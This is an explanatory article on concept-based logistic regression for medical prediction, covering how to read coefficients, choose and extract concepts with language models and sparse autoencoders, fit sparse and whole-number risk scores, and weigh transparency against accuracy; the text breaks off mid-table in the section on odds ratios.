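# Logistic regression on concept features: reading the coefficients and weighing transparency against accuracy

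## What a concept-based logistic regression is

A concept-based logistic regression is a classifier with two stages. The first stage turns an image or a text into a short list of features with human-readable names, such as "irregular border" or "note mentions a seizure". The second stage is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that weighs those features and returns the probability of an outcome. Much of the interest comes from medicine, where a doctor may want to see the basis for a risk estimate before acting on it.

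Take a photograph of a mole. A dermatologist wants the probability that it is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The first stage, the concept extractor, answers four questions about the picture. Is the border irregular? Is there more than one colour? Is there a blue-white veil, a hazy bluish film over part of the lesion? Is the pigment even? Each answer is the value of one concept feature. Suppose they come back yes, yes, no, no. From here on the photograph plays no part. The second stage receives four numbers, 1 for yes and 0 for no, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds a constant. With weights invented to keep the arithmetic short, the calculation looks like this:

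| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −3.00 |
| Irregular border | 1 | +1.11 | +1.11 |
| More than one colour | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Blue-white veil | 0 | +1.90 | 0 |
| Even pigment | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Total | | | −1.39 |

A total of −1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.20, one chance in five.

### From a sum to a probability

For any number k of concept features, the model is

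p = sigmoid(b0 + b1c1 + b2c2 + ... + bkck)

where p is the probability of the outcome, c1 to ck are the concept values, b1 to bk are the coefficients (the weights in the table) and b0 is the intercept (the constant). The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1.

The sum inside the brackets is a log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the natural logarithm of 0.25 is −1.39. The sigmoid converts log-odds back to a probability. The model adds log-odds rather than probabilities because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so every combination of features gives a valid probability. Repeatedly adding fixed amounts to a probability would eventually push it past 1. A coefficient is therefore the change in the log-odds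 when its feature rises by one unit and the model's other features stay fixed. If the extractor had found a veil on the mole, the total would have risen by 1.90 to 0.51, which gives odds of 1.67 and a probability of 0.62.

Coefficients are estimated from data, and the coefficient for a single yes-or-no feature can be calculated by hand. *Super-High Magnification Dermoscopy in 190 Clinically Atypical Pigmented Lesions* reports a blue-white veil in 49 of 73 malignant lesions and 18 of 117 benign ones. The odds of malignancy were therefore 49 to 18, or 2.72, among lesions with a veil and 24 to 99, or 0.24, among those without. In a model with only this feature, the intercept is the natural logarithm of the odds without a veil, −1.42. The coefficient is the difference between the log odds of the two groups, 2.42. With several features, software has to search for the coefficients that make the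 observed diagnoses most probable.

A single clinical sign is not enough. In the same counts, a third of the malignant lesions had no veil. Irregular pigmentation, which is on the same standard checklist, appeared in 34% of the benign lesions and 32% of the malignant ones, so on its own it would have a coefficient near zero.

### Hard, soft and sparse

The four answers about the mole were hard concepts, which take only the values 0 and 1. Soft concepts take a continuous score, such as a probability or a similarity. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2023), in *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models*, used soft concepts to detect melanoma. They adapted CLIP, a network that places pictures and phrases in a common space, to skin lesions. For each concept on a list that dermatologists had selected, their system measures how close the photograph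 lies to the concept's name in that space. It multiplies each similarity by a melanoma coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold, which the researchers tuned on separate images. The system classifies the lesion as melanoma or not, whereas a full logistic regression would give a probability. The researchers took the coefficients from a linear model that Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model*, had developed around their own dermatology network, MONET.

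Soft values preserve the extractor's level of confidence, whereas a hard extractor outputs 1 whether its confidence was barely high enough or close to certainty. Some modellers still prefer hard values, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives two reasons: they avoid concept leakage, in which a value carries information beyond the concept it is named for, and they are easier for a user to correct.

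In a sparse model, only a few features have nonzero coefficients, though there is no fixed cutoff for "a few". Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, limited a model for head injuries in children to five concepts. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a logistic regression with a penalty that drives weak coefficients to zero kept 40 concepts for classifying the sample size of clinical trials and 222 for predicting adverse events. All three models count as sparse by this definition, but only the five-concept model is small enough for a person to keep in mind all at once.

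### Two measures of performance

A model like this can be judged on discrimination and calibration, which *Modern risk stratification in coronary heart disease* lists among the things that determine a risk score's performance. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in five moles given a melanoma probability of 0.20 should turn out to be melanomas.

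A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Adding 1 to the intercept raises every patient's probability but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Using a model on a different population can also spoil its calibration. In the series of 190 atypical lesions, 38% were malignant, because doctors had already found the lesions suspicious. In a general screening programme, where most moles are harmless, the one-feature veil model from that clinic would probably overstate nearly everyone's risk, even if the veil separated malignant from benign moles just as well.

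### Which part is transparent

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote the two stages as f(g(x)), where g maps the raw input x to concept values and f maps those values to a prediction. A concept bottleneck model is any model whose prediction depends on the input only through its concept features, so f can take any form. Koh and colleagues used logistic regression to identify bird species, but they graded arthritis in knee x-rays with a small three-layer neural network, which has no single coefficient per concept. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, f is typically linear in cancer imaging, or at least monotonic, meaning that a rise in a concept always pushes the prediction the same way.

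With a logistic regression as f, the second stage is transparent in a strong sense. Anyone who has the concept values and the coefficients can redo the calculation by hand and get the same number. A doctor who thinks the extractor misread the border can change that 1 to a 0 and work out the new probability on the spot. (Koh and colleagues are careful about what such an edit means: it changes the model's prediction, and says nothing about what would happen if the concept changed in the patient.)

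The first stage, the extractor, can be a person with a checklist, but in recent work it is usually an opaque network, a neural network that computes its output from the raw image or text through internal values without human names. The table above fully explains why the result is 0.20, but there is often no complete explanation of why the extractor called the border irregular. People can, however, compare the extractor's answers with those of experts.

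*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, that takes some of its concepts from a language model. Against expert labels, the language model's answers had an F1 of 0.71 for pneumonia and 0.67 for cardiac failure. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases found, with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall was above 0.9 for both conditions, so precision must have been below 0.6 for pneumonia and only a little above 0.5 for cardiac failure. The paper calls these scores "strong", which is generous given that at least four in ten of the "yes" answers for pneumonia were wrong by the experts' standard. The regression uses those wrong answers in the same way as correct ones.

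An extractor can score well in testing and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) worried that a "wheel" detector might really detect metal, since the wheels in their training photographs belonged to cars, buses and other metallic objects. The labels "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in those photographs, but only 0.17 in a second collection that included carriages. After training on the first collection, the two detectors' predictions still had a correlation of 0.56 on the second. A careful choice of image features cut that to 0.28, still above the true 0.17.

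Still, the contributions in the table are the regression's actual calculation from the concept values onwards, whereas a post-hoc explanation of an opaque network is only an approximation. Suppose a network goes straight from the photograph to "melanoma, 0.20". An analyst can later try to predict "irregular border" from the network's internal values, or look for a neuron that fires when borders are irregular. Either way, the result is a second model that approximates the first, possibly a poor one. Koh and colleagues note that such methods can fail when the network never learned the concept, and that they offer no straightforward way to edit a concept and see the prediction change.

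Anyone deciding whether to use such a model needs to know what the coefficients mean, given that an extractor produced the values they multiply, and whether they show causes or only associations. They also need to know how much accuracy, if any, the model loses by predicting from named features.

### From bedside scores to language models

Doctors were adding up scores for named signs long before anyone trained a network to detect them. In *A Proposal for a New Method of Evaluation of the Newborn Infant*, Apgar (1953) introduced the Apgar score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, respiratory effort, reflex irritability, muscle tone and colour. According to *The Apgar score has survived the test of time* (2005), she chose signs that delivery room staff could easily learn to judge. The concept extractor here is a person at the bedside, and the weights were not fitted by regression.

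Later scores took their weights from data. To build a seven-point checklist for suspicious moles, Argenziano (1998), in *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions*, calculated odds ratios from 57 melanomas and 139 atypical lesions that were not melanomas, and sorted the signs into major and minor criteria. More recently, *Development and internal validation of an early inpatient risk score* converts a regression for deaths from acute pancreatitis to whole points: 1 for each completed decade of age, 4 for early failure of several organs, and 2 each for high readings on two blood tests. According to the paper, the points do not exactly represent the probabilities of the underlying model. Rounding loses some accuracy, but clinicians often accept this for a score that is easier to use. In acute coronary disease, the review of risk stratification cites a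 comparison in which the complex GRACE and PURSUIT scores predicted better than the simple TIMI score, but clinicians used TIMI more because the other two were difficult to apply at the bedside.

Computer vision developed its own form of named features. In 2009 several groups trained classifiers to recognise describable properties, which they called attributes, and then used the attributes for another task. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used traits such as gender and age to decide whether two photographs showed the same face. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with a table linking the animals to 85 attributes. They showed that a system could recognise a species absent from its training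 images using only a list of that species' attributes. Farhadi and colleagues had people label everyday objects with 64 attributes. But neural networks that went directly from pixels to labels soon became more accurate than these systems, and the belief took hold that there is a trade-off between named features and accuracy.

Koh and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020, named it the concept bottleneck model, and reported accuracy competitive with standard networks. Their method still needed people to label the concepts in the training images, with 112 attributes for the bird images. In medicine, this labelling is slow and requires specialists, who are scarce. Dermatology still seemed a natural place to try the method because its clinicians already organise their practice around the form of lesions, as *DermoGPT* (2026) points out.

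From 2023, labelling concepts became less of a bottleneck. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) credits networks that match images with text, especially CLIP, because they can score a picture against any phrase without concept labels. Around the same time, researchers began asking language models to propose the concepts, though Patrício and colleagues found that longer descriptions from ChatGPT brought no significant improvement over the dermatologists' own short terms. Researchers have since used language models to extract concepts from text as well. In Feng and colleagues' system, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes, and a linear model turns the answers into a risk.

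When an extractor can answer almost any question, the hard part is deciding what to ask. Feng and colleagues give smoking as an example. A clinical note might show that a patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit, and each of those is a different feature with its own coefficient.

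## Choosing the concepts and fitting a sparse model

### Where candidate concepts come from

The oldest source of questions is a specialist. Some problems already have checklists, such as the seven-point list for moles, and textbooks describe the signs of many others. When neither is suitable, an expert can write the questions. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) asked a radiologist on their team for the yes/no questions a radiologist would use to sort chest X-ray reports into categories such as fracture or pneumonia. The list had 105 features, including whether the patient has a normal cardiac silhouette, the outline of the heart on the film. Doctors already understand such questions, and each is included for a medical reason. But the list is limited to what the expert thinks of, and few specialists have time to write one for every new task.

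Language models can suggest concepts more quickly than a human expert. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built image classifiers without an expert. For each class of object, they asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, for the features most important for recognising it, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. GPT-3 gave many messy answers, so they deleted phrases over 30 characters long, near-duplicates and concepts that hardly any training image seemed to show. They also removed concepts too close to the name of a class, because a lemon classifier whose main concept is "lemon" doesn't explain its predictions. McInerney and colleagues had the same problem with their human expert, a radiologist, whose questions covered two of the findings that the model was supposed to predict. They left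 those two findings out of the results.

A language model lists what people write about an object, which may include things a photograph doesn't show. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) object in *Discover-then-Name* that some proposed concepts are not visual, and that the network isn't guaranteed to detect the rest. They instead find the concepts the network already detects, then look for names for them.

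### Sparse autoencoders

The internal values of a network form a list of numbers, its activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor concept feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. In the version that Rao and colleagues use, the calculation has two steps:

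z = ReLU(W1a)

â = W2z

Here a is the list of activations, and W1 and W2 are tables of weights learned in training. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The longer list is z, and â is an attempt to rebuild the original activations from it. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|zj|

The first term is the error in reconstructing a. The second penalizes each nonzero entry of z in proportion to its size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to represent a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Training the autoencoder requires no labels. The text classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, has 768 activations, which its autoencoder turns into 6,144 features with only 8 active at a time.

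The features come without names, but each has a direction in W2. When the original network is CLIP, that direction lies in the same space as CLIP's representations of words, so Rao and colleagues compared each direction with the 20,000 most frequent English words and named the feature after the closest. In their example, a picture strongly activates "colorful", "spheres" and "fence", and the classifier predicts "ball pit". For text, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask for a short description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how to score that description. The language model predicts from the description alone where the feature will be active in a new text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

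Such names can still be wrong. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a feature matches any human concept. They asked people whether the images that most activated a feature had something recognisable in common. People rated the autoencoder's features higher than CLIP's raw activations, but gave lower ratings to features that matched their assigned words less closely. A poor match is therefore a good reason to drop a feature. A vocabulary of single words also leaves out concepts that need a phrase, such as "irregular border".

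Another check is to run the autoencoder on an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) includes a copy of a medical image network with random weights as a baseline. If the random copy's features looked just as meaningful as the trained network's, the features would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned.

Prediction doesn't require naming most of the features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the autoencoder encodes every document, a sparse regression picks the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model names only those. Such research has found that "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicts engagement with news and "mentions issues related to food safety" predicts low restaurant ratings.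 *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are good mainly for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to list. They are less useful when the concepts are already known, as when a dermatologist has a checklist.

"Sparse" here refers to the number of features active in a single input, which can still be large. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) allows at least 650 active concepts per image in its own decomposition method. Making the classifier on top sparse requires a separate step.

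### Assigning the values

Once the concepts are listed, every training case needs a value for each of them. Human annotation remains the standard against which researchers check other methods, but it is expensive. In the CUB dataset of bird photographs, a standard test for concept models, each image is annotated for 312 features, which comes to about 1.8 million annotations for the roughly 5,900 training images.

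A trained concept classifier reduces the work of labelling by hand. People label a sample, and a network trained on those labels then labels the remaining cases. Its errors are easy to measure on labelled cases held back from training. This method suits a short, fixed list of concepts that will stay in use for years, but every new concept needs a new round of hand labelling.

Oikarinen and colleagues avoided labelling by using CLIP's image-text similarity to score every training image against every concept. They then added a layer to a second network, which could be one already trained for the task, and trained the layer's outputs to rise and fall with CLIP's scores. The classifier uses these outputs instead of the scores themselves. Their measure of agreement between the outputs and the scores gives most weight to images that match a concept strongly, and they dropped any concept whose agreement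 on separate images stayed below 0.45. The method is practical for thousands of concepts, but a similarity score has no natural threshold for deciding whether a concept is present.

For text, the usual method is now to put the question to a language model. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, so that patients' records need not leave the hospital. Their system, CHiLL, splits a long note into pieces, asks each question of each piece and keeps the highest value. A hard value is 1 if "yes" is the model's most probable next word. The soft value is

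P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the language model gives to each word. A logistic regression then uses these values as its inputs.

Soft values beat hard values in every test, by 0.023 to 0.088 AUC. With soft values, CHiLL predicted readmission and death in hospital about as well as, or better than, a regression on the hospital's own diagnosis codes. It did worse than a fine-tuned neural language model and a logistic regression on up to 30,000 individual words. Those two baselines had an unfair advantage in the X-ray task, because many reports stated the answer.

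McInerney and colleagues also checked whether the coefficients made medical sense. Before seeing the model, the radiologist had marked which features were relevant to each category. If relevant features have the largest coefficients, ranking the features by coefficient should separate them from irrelevant ones. On average this ranking had an AUC of 0.67, and for lung opacity only 0.29, which is worse than chance. They write that the weights "align well with clinical expectations", but 0.67 is modest. In the readmission model, coronary atherosclerosis was a top feature, which made no sense to the researchers. It was not one when they used the hospital's codes, so they suspected extraction errors. Flan-T5 is weak by today's standards, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

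A second prompt can make the model's answers easier to check. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues first ask a language model whether a note contains evidence of a condition and, if it answers yes, ask it to write out the evidence. A reviewer can then compare that evidence with the note instead of having to trust a 1 with no explanation. But the model writes the evidence in its own words and may invent it.

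### What makes a question well posed

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), whose group later built the five-concept head-injury model, included rules for writing questions in their prompts in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. A question may not join two unrelated properties, as in "stomach pain or being female", because its coefficient wouldn't describe either property on its own. Both yes and no answers must occur in the data, because a feature that is always 1 can't be distinguished from the intercept. Asking whether the patient is sick is therefore a poor question, since almost every hospital note says so. The terms must also be clear, unlike "experiencing difficulty", which might refer to money or to walking. Finally, the answers to a new question should not match, or be the opposite of, the answers to an existing one in more than 95% of cases, which rules out "high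 blood pressure" when "hypertension" is already on the list.

The period matters too, so the same researchers' test questions ask about smoking "in the present or the past". A question about what a note mentions also differs from one about the patient, because a 0 for "Does the note mention the patient smoking?" may mean that the patient doesn't smoke or that the doctor wrote nothing about smoking.

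### How a penalty removes concepts

A list of several hundred candidates is too long for anyone to read as a model. The standard way to shorten it is to fit the regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. An ordinary logistic regression minimises the average loss

L = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yisi))

where n is the number of cases, si is the log-odds that the model gives case i, and yi is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. The lasso minimises

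L + λ Σ|bj|

The sum is the L1 penalty. It adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients except the intercept, and a larger λ makes it heavier. Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty instead, the sum of the squared coefficients. The elastic net mixes the two:

L + λ(α Σ|bj| + (1 − α) Σbj²)

With α = 1 this is the lasso, and with α = 0 it is ridge regression.

The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because it grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is. Suppose that raising a coefficient from 0 at first improves the fit by 0.5 per unit, and λ is 0.6. Even a small increase adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit, so the best value is exactly 0. The L2 penalty grows with the square of the coefficient, so a small step away from 0 adds almost nothing to the penalty, and any feature that improves the fit at all keeps a nonzero coefficient.

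The invented mole weights from the first section show the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the features are uncorrelated and that moving a coefficient from its unpenalised value a to b raises the loss by ½(b − a)². With λ = 0.6, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by 0.6, or to exactly zero if it is closer than that, while ridge regression divides every coefficient by 2.2.

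| Feature | No penalty | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| More than one colour | 0.50 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Blue-white veil | 1.90 | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| Even pigment | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.36 |

The lasso has dropped one feature and shrunk the coefficients of the three that remain. A lasso coefficient is therefore a biased estimate of the feature's association with the outcome, and the size of the bias depends on λ. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) notes that the coefficients are also sensitive to how many features the regression starts with. To address this, it refits the model with different numbers of candidate features, from 16 to 256, and ranks each feature by its median position across the fits.

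A feature's units also affect its penalty, because a coefficient for age in years is a tenth of the coefficient for age in decades. Modellers therefore usually put all the features on a common scale before fitting.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Modellers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, five parts, fit the model on four and measure its performance on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set, then average the five results. After doing this for many values of λ, they choose the one with the best average. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) tried 1,100 combinations of α and λ and chose the one with the best cross-validated AUC among the models with few enough features. They warn that this AUC is too optimistic as an estimate of future performance, because it was also used to select the model.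 Avoiding this bias requires another round of cross-validation around the whole selection process.

The penalty that predicts best may leave too many concepts for a person to read. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose λ by the size of the model. With α at 0.99, almost a pure lasso, they adjusted λ until each class had between 25 and 35 nonzero weights. Their classifiers distinguish many classes at once, so each concept has a separate coefficient for each class. The results, from 2023, are accuracies on five standard image collections:

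| Dataset | Concepts | Standard network | Label-free concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

The concept model lost between 2 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. It was the first of its kind to work on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A person can understand why the model called one picture a lemon, but with 30 weights per class, the full model has 30,000 weights, too many for anyone to review that way.

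L1 is also only a proxy for the number of concepts, which is what a reader cares about. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, note that it is guaranteed to find the right sparse model only under conditions that rarely hold in practice. They prefer to penalise the count itself, known as the L0 penalty, and to measure the fit by the share of wrong classifications. The size of the penalty then determines how many errors a concept must prevent to be included. With a penalty of 0.01 and 1,000 training patients, it must prevent more than 10. They also allow the modeller to decide in advance whether a coefficient must be positive or negative, so that a known danger sign can't come out as protective. The drawback is that fitting the model takes more computation, because the software has to search through combinations of features instead of moving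 smoothly towards a solution.

### Whole-number scores

A model used at a bedside may need coefficients that are small whole numbers. CHADS2, a widely used score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a stroke risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose those points. The other traditional method is to fit a penalised regression and round its coefficients, but rounding can make the model much worse.

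*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what rounding loses. If the lasso returns the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, rounding them to integers gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature had about 1.7 times the weight of the second, but now they are equal, and the last three features have dropped out of the model. Multiplying all the coefficients by a constant before rounding preserves more detail, but someone has to choose the constant, and the lasso penalty has already shrunk the coefficients.

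RiskSLIM, the method in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches directly for whole-number coefficients between −5 and 5 instead of rounding. It minimises the logistic loss plus a small penalty for each feature used. When the search finishes, it proves that no better score exists within those limits, so if the score is not good enough, the modeller knows that the limits are the cause. Ustun and Rudin compared it with rounding on six datasets, allowing at most five features. For four of these datasets, the table gives the test AUC, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

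| Outcome | Rounded | Rescaled, then rounded | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Rearrest | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Response to telemarketing | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.760, 1.3% |

Rescaling before rounding mostly preserved the order of the cases, and for breast cancer it even had a slightly higher AUC than RiskSLIM. But it badly distorted the probabilities, and a risk score that is off by 16 percentage points on average is hard to defend. Rounding caused only part of this error, since the penalised models were already weak at this size. In the telemarketing data, plain rounding set every coefficient in the final model to zero, so the model gave every customer a risk of 11.9%. Its calibration looked excellent because the true average was 11.3%,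 but it couldn't tell one customer from another.

RiskSLIM can be slow. With a limit of 20 minutes, it proved its score optimal on only two of the six datasets. FasterRisk runs in minutes but doesn't prove that its score is optimal. It builds a model one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each step. Then it swaps single features in and out to collect other models that fit nearly as well. Finally, it tries about 20 multipliers on each model's coefficients and rounds the coefficients one by one, each time choosing the rounding that should worsen the fit least. In Liu and colleagues' tests, FasterRisk had higher AUCs than RiskSLIM, which ran out of time on a credit dataset whenever the model had more than one feature.

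One of its scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in patients sent for biopsy:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 |

A 50-year-old whose lesion has an irregular shape and neither kind of margin scores 4, which means a risk of 64.8%. If the margin is well defined, the total falls to −1 and the risk to 28.6%. Each point adds about 0.31 to the log-odds, so the score is still a logistic regression, with coefficients that are multiples of that step. This score had a test AUC of 0.853. FasterRisk also returned a second score for the same data, which uses an age of 45 or over instead of an oval shape and has a test AUC of 0.859. A doctor can pick the one that makes more medical sense.

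Point scores work best with hard concepts. If "irregular shape" had a soft value of 0.37, the user would have to multiply its 4 points by 0.37 and could no longer easily add up the score in their head.

### Searching without a fixed list

All of these fitting methods choose from an existing list of concepts. If the list lacks an important concept, no penalty can add it. Feng and colleagues designed BC-LLM to search for concepts while fitting the model, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

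To start, a language model writes short phrases describing each case, such as "diabetes" for a clinical note. A penalised regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns these into an initial set of yes/no questions. The number of questions is fixed, usually between 4 and 10. BC-LLM then takes each question in turn and tries to replace it:

1. It drops the question from the model and picks a random half of the data. On that half, it fits a regression to the remaining concepts and all the phrases, to see which phrases would add most to the prediction.
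2. The language model reads the list of top phrases and proposes about ten replacement questions, with a probability for each.
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every case.
4. The other half of the data decides whether a replacement goes in.

In its simplest form, with a single candidate, the last step depends on a ratio:

R = P(outcomes in the second half, using the candidate) / P(outcomes in the second half, using the old question)

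Both probabilities come from models trained on the first half. The candidate replaces the old question if R is 1 or more, and otherwise does so with probability R. Sometimes accepting a worse question keeps the search from getting stuck. With ten candidates, BC-LLM first draws one at random, favouring those that predict well, and adjusts R to account for this.

The split leaves data for testing the language model's proposals and catching its mistakes. If the model saw no data, it would propose many irrelevant questions, which would slow the search. Feng and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the search converges on the best set of concepts even if the language model estimates probabilities poorly. One of the proof's conditions is that the model always has some minimum chance of proposing a correct concept, so the search cannot find a question that the model would never propose.

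BC-LLM goes through the whole set of questions about five times and keeps the models from the later rounds. The share of those models that contain a concept indicates how certain it is that the concept belongs. The final prediction averages over the models, so there is no single table of coefficients unless the user picks one model.

The researchers describe the method as much less work than annotating hundreds or thousands of concepts in advance. With four questions and five passes, the language model reads each note 20 times and answers about ten questions each time. That is about 200 answers per note, so the saving over a fixed list of a few hundred questions is less than this description suggests.

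### How well BC-LLM worked

The first test used the CUB photographs. Feng and colleagues grouped the 200 species into families, which gave 37 tasks, each of which was to tell related species apart. They didn't tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, that it was predicting species. The table shows averages over the tasks, with 95% intervals for accuracy. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

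| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.680 (0.614–0.747) | 0.874 | 0.428 |
| ResNet (opaque network) | 0.664 (0.613–0.716) | 0.853 | 0.457 |
| Concepts chosen and labelled by people | 0.658 (0.591–0.725) | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Language-model concepts, no repeated search | 0.640 (0.573–0.707) | 0.810 | 0.452 |
| Concepts added one at a time to fix errors | 0.538 (0.463–0.614) | 0.722 | 0.577 |

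A further model, which drew on 370 concepts that a language model had suggested in advance, reached an accuracy of 0.555.

BC-LLM has the best figures, but its interval for accuracy overlaps almost entirely with the ResNet's. The ResNet was also a weak baseline, because the researchers tuned only its last layer, on small sets of photographs, while BC-LLM used the far larger GPT-4o-mini to examine the images. The result shows that a few yes/no questions can match a lightly adapted network when training images are scarce. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, accuracy was 0.665, level with the ResNet.

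They also tested each model on birds of a species it had not trained on, where a good model should spread its probability over several classes. BC-LLM did this more than the other concept models but less than the ResNet. In another test, the model for buntings, which are small and often colourful birds, received a picture of a dog wearing rainbow wings. The language model gave a score of 0.5 for vibrant feathers, with the explanation that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers. A person reading this output could immediately see that something was wrong.

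The second test checked whether BC-LLM could find concepts already known to be right. The researchers took real clinical notes and made up an outcome that depended on five facts: whether the patient drank, smoked, used recreational drugs, was unemployed or was retired. BC-LLM had to find these without any hint of what it was predicting. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model given the five true questions, and it recovered more of them than the rival methods did. It could not identify a single wording for smoking, because several versions gave nearly the same answers. The test favored BC-LLM because the made-up outcome came from a logistic regression on yes/no questions, the kind of model that BC-LLM fits, and real outcomes rarely follow such a model so closely.

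The third test was a real problem, predicting which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. The hospital already had a model that did this from laboratory results and other structured data, with an AUC of 0.60. BC-LLM added four concepts from the discharge notes to that model's risk estimate, training on 1,000 patients. On 500 others, the AUC rose to 0.64, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.70. The two other methods of finding concepts with a language model both reached 0.59. The gain is encouraging but uncertain, since 0.60 lies well inside the new interval, and a model with an AUC of 0.64 is still a poor basis for decisions about individual patients.

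Four clinicians then rated the concepts for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), without knowing which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1. The clinicians liked that the hospital could act on some of them, such as whether follow-up appointments were scheduled. They also valued the substance dependence concept, which doctors often mention in notes but rarely enter in the structured record.

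A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the models that BC-LLM kept. The next most common concept, "complex medical history", appeared in 59%. It seems to break the rule against questions without a clear yes or no, since two doctors could easily disagree about whether a patient's history is complex. That ambiguity would also make its coefficient hard to interpret.

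## How to read a coefficient

Suppose a hospital uses a small melanoma model with four hard concepts. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | |
| Blue-white veil | +1.6 | 4.95 |
| Irregular pigment network | +1.2 | 3.32 |
| Regression structures | +0.9 | 2.46 |
| Symmetry | −0.8 | 0.45 |

A pigment network is a mesh of brown lines, and it is irregular when the lines vary in thickness and spacing. Regression structures are scar-like or peppered patches where part of the lesion has faded. The odds ratio is the exponential of the coefficient. The predicted odds of melanoma are 4.95 times as high for a lesion with a veil as for an otherwise identical lesion without one, and less than half as high for a symmetrical lesion as for an asymmetrical one.

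### Odds ratios and probabilities

The factor of 4.95 is the same for every lesion. The change in probability is not, because it depends on the other signs:

| Other signs present | Risk without veil | Risk with veil | Difference | Risk ratio |
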